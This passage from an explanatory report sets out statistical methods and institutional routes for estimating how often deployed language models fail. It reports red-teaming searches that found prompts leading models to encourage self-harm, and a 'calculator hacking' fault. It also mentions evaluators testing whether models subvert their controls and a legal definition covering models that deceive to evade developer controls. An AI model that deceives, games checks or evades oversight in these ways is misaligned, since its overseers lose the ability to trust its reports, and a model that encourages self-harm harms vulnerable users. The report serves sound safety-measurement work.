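The "30 times" figure applies to ranking requests, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri scored each method by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen request that eventually succeeds gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The AUROC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Their version of importance sampling used the unsafe model directly as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues found helpful. They observed the straight line in one pair of models and warn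 that it may not hold elsewhere.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another family of methods, called splitting, divides one very unlikely event into several fairly likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a 10% chance of following from the last. Researchers draw a sample, keep the 10% that come closest to failure, make varied copies of these, and repeat the selection until they reach actual failures. In the ideal case, where the samples at each stage are independent, a 10% standard error requires 4,500 samples per stage, or 22,500 in all. Splitting therefore needs many more samples than the 900 required with an ideal proposal, but it doesn't require researchers to build a proposal.

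*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while the model is still writing. Suppose a model has written the first few words of 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and its internal activations suggest that two of them may turn harmful. The algorithm draws 50 copies from those two and 50 from the other 98. The two had a total weight of 0.02, so each of their 50 copies has a weight of 0.0004. The other 98 had a total weight of 0.98, so each of the 50 drawn from them has a weight of 0.0196. If five of the 50 copies drawn from the first two end in failure, they add 0.002 to the estimated failure rate.

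The model under test writes every token, so there is no mismatch with a proposal distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped. But if the early signal does not predict well what comes later, the algorithm copies the wrong responses, and the estimate is at least as noisy as one from plain sampling.

Other researchers have used similar methods to estimate much smaller probabilities. According to the summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties that should occur once in a hundred trillion texts. The properties were measures of readability in the output of a model trained on very simple stories. A formula can score readability, which avoids the errors of a model-based grader.

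Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to Wu and Hilton's question of how often a random prompt leads to a given token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier methods that searched through actual prompts often found none that produced the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu search through the model's activations instead. Activations are continuous numbers, so the algorithm can move gradually towards the region where the model outputs the target token. However, the method has to assume a distribution for typical activations, and any error in that distribution carries over into the estimate.

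On small models with one to four layers, this method gave the best results in two out of three cases, with a near tie in the third, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method did better because it tends to guess too high. A company looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the older, more cautious method, while one deciding which of a hundred possible faults to investigate first would lose time on faults whose likelihood it exaggerates.

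### Without access to the model's internals

Most of these methods need the model's activations or token probabilities, which companies seldom share in full. The straight-line forecast can work without them, as in the keyword test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only if researchers sample many answers to every prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a splitting method, RARETRAP, that needs only prompts and responses. It turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt using the vocabulary of a separate, open model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt. As in other splitting methods, the algorithm keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, varies them, and multiplies the shares that pass each stage.

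The researchers applied it to 10 open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long answers and, in the open-weight models only, endless repetition. Both behaviours waste computing power and are easy to score. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to trigger severe cases and estimate their probability, but an estimate from so few can't be precise. For example, if a first stage keeps 10% of 100 prompts and 5 of the next 100 reach the target, the estimate is 0.5%, with a standard error of about half the estimate even under ideal conditions.

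The larger problem is that the 0.5% refers to RARETRAP's prompts, which are strings of tokens produced from random numbers. Few users would write anything like them. The estimates also changed substantially when the researchers used a different open model to generate the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as "controlled reference measures", useful for comparing models, rather than as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

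### Finding a failure doesn't give its probability

If the goal is only to find failures, researchers can search for them directly. An automated search tries a prompt, measures how close the response comes to the behaviour, and adjusts the next prompt to get closer. A prompt that produces the behaviour proves that the failure is possible. But the search chooses prompts that seem likely to work, so its success rate depends on how effective the search is and does not measure how often users send similar prompts.

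*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from Transluce, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of prompts that lead six open-weight models to behave strangely. Some of the results are merely odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about ethics, while others encourage self-harm. The researchers sampled many responses for each pattern and found that the strange behaviour occurred at rates from 1% to nearly 100%.

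These figures, like failure rates on hard prompts, don't account for how common the prompts are in real traffic. If prompts matching a pattern produce failures 10% of the time, they add 1 in 10,000 to the prevalence when they make up 1 in 1,000 real prompts, but only 1 in 10 million when they make up 1 in a million.

If a behaviour is so rare that no ordinary sample shows it, every prompt a search tries scores zero, and the scores don't show which prompts are closer to producing it. Transluce addresses this with a *propensity bound*. In a summary of its work that appears on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page for job seekers, Transluce describes this as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language.

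The bound uses a separate proposal model, as importance sampling does. A simple version shows the principle. Suppose every response from the proposal exhibits the behaviour. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (a fact known as Jensen's inequality), so

ln *p* ≥ average of ln *w*.

If half of the proposal's responses have a weight of 1 in 10,000 and half a weight of 1 in a million, the bound on *p* is 1 in 100,000. The average weight is about 1 in 20,000, so the true probability is at least five times the bound. The bound is useful for the search because it changes smoothly from prompt to prompt, even when all the probabilities are far too small to measure by sampling. Transluce trained AI agents to raise the bound, and the agents found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

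The propensity bound thus connects a search to a probability, but only for a given prompt. Schwettmann acknowledges in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce's searches find situations that may trigger a behaviour without showing how likely those situations are in the real world. Schwettmann suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where researchers have access to it, or on realistic simulated users. A low bound also doesn't show that a behaviour is rare, since the true probability could be far higher.

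### Which prompts?

A company with production traffic can oversample risky conversation openings, as Williams and colleagues suggested for deployment simulation. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million responses, and a lightweight classifier picks out the riskiest 1% of past openings, which account for 90% of the failures. If the company replays 100,000 openings from this group and 100,000 from the rest, it should expect about 0.9 failures, compared with 0.02 in a random sample of the same total size. Because the risky group makes up 1% of openings, each failure found there adds 0.01/100,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the estimated failure rate.

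That is a big improvement, and estimating each risky prompt's elicitation probability by importance sampling could improve it further. But 100,000 clean responses from the remaining 99% of traffic rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000 there, which is 300 times the rate the company is trying to measure. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well the classifier identifies where failures happen.

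The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones, but people who want to misuse a model change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a milder change in the password game. They tested the model on the weakest kind of attack, then simulated its deployment against stronger ones, and the forecast's average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

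### One false alarm can swamp the estimate

Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the target's responses, not how often those responses are failures. The ideal proposal described earlier gives 90 failures and 810 harmless responses in 900 samples. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, it is more likely than not to flag at least one of the 810. Harmless responses are slightly less common under the proposal than under the target, so each has a weight of about 1.1. One false alarm therefore adds 1.1/900, or about 1 in 800, to the estimate, which is more than 100 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

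The sample contains only about 90 flagged responses, so people can read them all. In a plain sample of 10 million, the same grader would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because reviewing the flagged responses won't reveal any subtle harmful answers the grader overlooked. The altered model may also fail in more obvious ways than the original does.

Forecasts from the ten highest scores have a similar weakness. If a grader often misreads the answers to a few odd prompts, those prompts will probably be among the ten, and the forecast will extrapolate from the grader's mistakes. Searches are more vulnerable because they steer towards prompts that trigger such mistakes. An early grader for *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm, and Chowdhury and colleagues had to revise their grading instructions over several rounds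 of human review.

If researchers revise their definition of a failure, samples from a proposal designed for the old definition can become useless, because that proposal may hardly ever produce the responses that now count as failures. Liu and colleagues present the ability to reuse samples as an advantage of their method. It draws every response from the original model, so researchers can grade the same responses again under the new definition and still get an estimate that is correct on average.

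### A failure that the method never reaches

Each of these methods relies on a guess about what failure looks like. Importance sampling depends on the unsafe model failing in the same ways as the real one, splitting depends on failure showing the expected early signs, and the straight-line extrapolation depends on the test containing the relevant kinds of prompt. If the real failure is of another kind, all of them can produce a precise and very small estimate that misses it.

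Researchers can catch some of these errors by estimating the same probability with two proposals built in different ways. In the earlier example, a second proposal that often produced subtle harmful answers would give an estimate that included them, and the disagreement would show that at least one estimate was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both proposals may miss the same kind of answer.

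A plain random sample doesn't depend on any of these guesses, although it still needs a grader that recognises the failure. If the grader finds no failures in 300,000 responses, the upper limit on the total rate of failures it can recognise is about 1 in 100,000. So if importance sampling estimates the rate at 1 in 100 million, a failure that its proposal distribution never produces could still be up to 1,000 times as common as that estimate.

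## What can people outside the company measure?

A company can estimate how often a fault occurs by counting cases in a random sample of its production traffic. Outsiders usually can't, because they can't pick conversations at random and don't know how many took place, so they can't turn a set of examples into a rate. They rarely see the model's reasoning or its tool logs, which may contain the only evidence of a fault like calculator hacking. They may also not know when the company changed the model or its standing instructions, so if a fault becomes more common between June and July, they can't tell whether an update caused it.

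Companies sometimes share part of this, with conditions. For a June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI let METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Most outsiders have to rely on substitutes, such as WildChat's public conversations.

### Incident databases

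The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm from AI. They draw on the news media and link each entry to its source. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined the three and obtained 9,705 news articles.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the route into an AI incident database to a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make it public. The report then has to reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral and forces the company to comment will probably get through, but slightly worse answers for a million people probably won't, because there is no single event for a journalist to describe. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving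 children, says that, for this reason, the databases probably under-count harms such as growing dependence and subtle persuasion.

The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. Trends are also hard to interpret, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on them. More public interest in AI brings more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper.

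Rankings of companies by incident count also depend on how many people use each company's products and how much the press covers them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and many reporters writing about it, and the incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study. A smaller company's model could fail ten times as often per conversation and hardly appear in them.

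A database can still show that a kind of failure has happened and how it happened. For a narrow, well-documented category such as deaths, it also gives a minimum count, if someone has checked the entries for duplicates and verified that AI was the cause.

### Flaw disclosure

Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending these to AI faults of all kinds. Researchers would file reports on a standard form, with enough detail for others to reproduce the fault. Companies would accept the reports and promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same fault.

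Companies have adopted parts of this idea at most. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have paid outsiders for finding ways around their models' safeguards. These bounties reward working attacks, so they don't cover evidence that a chatbot is slightly too flattering to everyone.

A good flaw report can include a measurement. If a researcher sends one prompt 100 times and the model fails 30 times, the elicitation probability for that prompt is about 30%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 40%. This doesn't measure how many users send similar prompts. The number of reports in a shared system also wouldn't show which model was worst, since researchers would presumably spend more time on the famous ones. The main benefit of reporting would be faster fixes. For example, a Codex user's detailed account of a startup fault led to a fix the next day.

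### Who donates their chats?

Users can download their ChatGPT histories and give them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes data collected from 300 people who used their right under EU data-protection law to obtain it. Participants could also donate the list of responses they had rated. Lists like these would let outsiders calculate what share of responses people rate, though only for people willing to donate. Anthropic's study of thumbs-up ratings doesn't include that figure.

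A larger collection comes from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where researchers recruited users through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that the collection contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses histories from the same four countries to study how safe medical answers are, and describes its participants as a convenience sample. Because the histories are complete, researchers can follow one person's questions across months of separate chats, which a grader that reads single messages can't do.

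For rare faults, though, the sample is effectively much smaller than the number of conversations suggests, because each donor contributed about 162 on average. If the correlation between conversations from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 161 × 0.1 ≈ 17, and the collection provides about as much information as 12,000 independent conversations. Finding no cases would then rule out only rates above about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 68,000 if every conversation had come from a different person.

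Donors also differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and compared the 237 who donated chats with those who didn't. Users who were single, had used the service for longer or told the chatbot more about themselves were more likely to donate, while those who had higher well-being or used the chatbot more intensively were less likely to. A count of distressed conversations among donors could therefore be too high because unhappy people donate more, or too low because the heaviest users donate less. Donors could also delete sensitive passages before sending their chats.

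The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each participant's chance of donating, then corrects the results for unmeasured traits that affect both donation and the outcome. The correction relies on assumptions about those traits that the researchers can't fully test with their data. It also can only account for differences between donors and the other people in the survey, who may not resemble Character.AI's users in general.

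Letting donors choose which chats to share adds another bias. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from two companion apps, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. They added 386 transcripts from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. In the experiment, the researchers knew exactly which model and instructions produced each reply, but the chatbot was their own, not a commercial companion.

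### Seven chatbots and the midterms

Outsiders can also ask the questions themselves. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consulting firm ask seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common voter questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

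Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) found that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers had an outdated or wrong fact, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted the answer might not have found out until it was too late to register.

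This kind of test supplies the missing total, because the researchers know how many answers they collected. They can also check those answers against voting rules. But the 13.9% applies to the questions on the list, weighted by how often the researchers asked each one. People may ask a chatbot longer or more personal questions than they type into Google, and they ask some questions far more often than others.

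The definition of failure matters at least as much. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covers a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. Leaving out a district is a different fault from giving a false deadline, so these figures don't contradict each other.

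Outsiders can't convert any of these rates into a number of misled voters. If a million people each asked one question about how to vote, an error rate of 5.9% would mean 59,000 potentially misleading answers; if ten million did, it would mean 590,000. Surveys help a little. In one cited by Schaul and Duncan, two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI, but the survey doesn't show how many asked about deadlines or which chatbot they used.

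Comparisons within the test are more reliable than its overall failure rate. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and in English, they got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. Unrepresentative questions could change the size of that gap, but they are unlikely to have caused it on their own.

### The developer interface or the app?

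Anthropic objected to the result for Claude. Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web.

The objection is reasonable in principle. A program that sends prompts through a developer interface (an API) reaches the model, but an app may add its own standing instructions, a search tool or a notice that directs voters to an official site. An app can also perform worse than the API. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect developers who used the same models through the API, so a test through the API would have missed the problem.

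To settle the question, the researchers would have to send the same prompts through both routes on the same days and publish both error rates. If the check was small, rates described as "comparable" could still differ a lot. With 300 unrelated prompts on each route and an error rate of about one-third, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 7.5 percentage points. The researchers could easily miss safeguards that cut Claude's error rate from 33% to 27%, though even 27% would be well above ChatGPT's one in ten.

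Testing through the app has its own drawbacks. In an audit of Amazon's Rufus, researchers had to enter all 720 prompts by hand. An app may also respond to an account's history or location, so a new test account may get different answers than a regular user would.

### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides which information falls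 into them. Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed an August report for METR, but it could have blocked the whole review. METR had better terms for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic could redact but not block. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers have to take a good deal on trust, although METR lists the important evidence it had to leave out.

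OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has narrower terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from past training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. They can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information.

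Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month stay at OpenAI by six people to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. What OpenAI's employees tell Apollo is hard to use as evidence, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

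None of the OpenAI assessments seems designed to check how often failures occur in public use. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that they focus on "models during training and internal use". Transluce may come closest, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation, and a test that misses half the cases will make a behaviour look rarer than it is. But Transluce would still need production traffic to measure how often users encounter the behaviour. METR has broad enough access at Anthropic that it might be able to check a rate, and a rate alone would hardly count as customer data, but Anthropic hasn't announced such an assessment.

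The check doesn't have to be large. If a company claims that 10% of conversations contain flattery, the assessor could label 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the full log, without seeing the company's labels. The resulting estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. For a claim of 35 cases per 100,000, the assessor could read all 350 or so flagged responses in a sample of a million and count the false alarms. Missed cases would be harder to find, for the same reasons that the company's own reviewers struggle to find them. In either case, the assessor has to choose the sample, because the company could otherwise leave out its worst product or worst week.

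### What the law counts as an incident

The European Union and California both require AI companies to report certain failures. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to report such incidents without undue delay since August 2025. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report, including 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or rights. A similar duty covers high-risk systems, such as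 software that screens job applicants, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of the largest models and is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) that results in death or injury
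- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger.

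Would a slight harm to millions of people meet either definition? The four cases below are invented.

| Case | EU serious incident? | California critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery makes 10 million people a little less willing to apologise | No | No |
| A million speakers of one dialect get three more poor answers in every hundred | Possibly, if it breaches equality law | No |
| Wrong tax advice costs 100 million people $11 each | Doubtful, since no one's loss is serious | No, although the total is $1.1 billion |
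| Advice to wait raises 10 million patients' risk of death by one in a million | Yes in principle, with about ten deaths expected | No |

The EU's definition covers the last case because "indirectly" is a broad word. But the company would have to learn of a death and have reason to connect it with the chatbot. Ten extra deaths among 10 million patients would be too few to notice in hospital statistics, and each family would see an illness that a doctor had treated too late. The tax case isn't covered in California because many separate answers aren't a single incident, and bad tax advice isn't one of the listed kinds.

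### Thresholds or published rates?

Limiting mandatory reports to severe cases makes those cases harder to overlook. If calculator hacking had been as common across ChatGPT as it was in GPT-5.4's traffic, the 18 billion messages sent each week in July 2025 would have produced about six million cases a week. An agency that received a report on each could easily miss one about a death. A threshold also makes clear what companies must do within days, when a quick response might prevent further harm.

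Lowering the threshold wouldn't deal with widespread slight harms, because the problem is reporting them one at a time. A published rate would summarise six million cases in one number. The public could see whether it had tripled after an update, and researchers could judge whether a harm too small to interest a court was large in total. OpenAI has shown this is feasible by publishing production rates for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, but it chose the behaviours and the timing. Neither law requires a company to publish how often a fault occurs.

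The main objection is that rates may penalise companies for looking carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies' published counts, such as the number of accounts Anthropic bans, partly reflect how much they spend on detection. A company whose grader catches 90% of cases would report twice the rate of a rival whose grader catches 45%, even if their models failed equally often. Companies would therefore need to publish each rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the unit counted, the traffic excluded and a margin of error. Even then, comparing companies would be risky unless an outside assessor had tested both graders on the same responses. Changes in one company's rate over time would be easier to interpret, if the company regraded old samples whenever it changed the grader.

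### Privacy

If a company gave outsiders more data, such as a random sample of ordinary conversations, it could expose users who never agreed to take part, even if their names were removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what AI systems can infer about people from donated chats after identifying details are removed. The researchers also collected data on Indian participants' caste but left it out of the analysis because predicting caste is so sensitive.

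Researchers can reduce the risk and still measure failures. In a study based on the donations from the four countries, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used software that removed names and contact details on each participant's device before anything was sent. They released labels for each conversation, such as its topic and language, but not the text. With company data, outsiders could write the instructions for a grader and receive only the count. An assessor embedded at the company could read a random subset of the data there to check that the grader worked.

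Differential privacy, the guarantee behind *Urania*, reduces accuracy very little when a company publishes only a count. Suppose a company samples one response from each of a million users and finds 352 cases. Before publishing the count, it can add a random number, typically one or two in either direction, to hide whether any one person is among the cases. A count of 352 already varies by about 19 through chance, so the added noise makes practically no difference.

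That protection works much less well for the rarest failures. If there are only three cases, a random change of one or two greatly distorts the count, and an engineer needs to read the conversations, not just count them. The unusual details in those conversations may also identify the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paraphrased their published examples and avoided any that depended on a rare combination of traits. Anthropic's clustering tool hides small groups for the same reason. A few people allowed to read the original conversations under strict conditions can learn things about these failures that no public dataset could safely contain.
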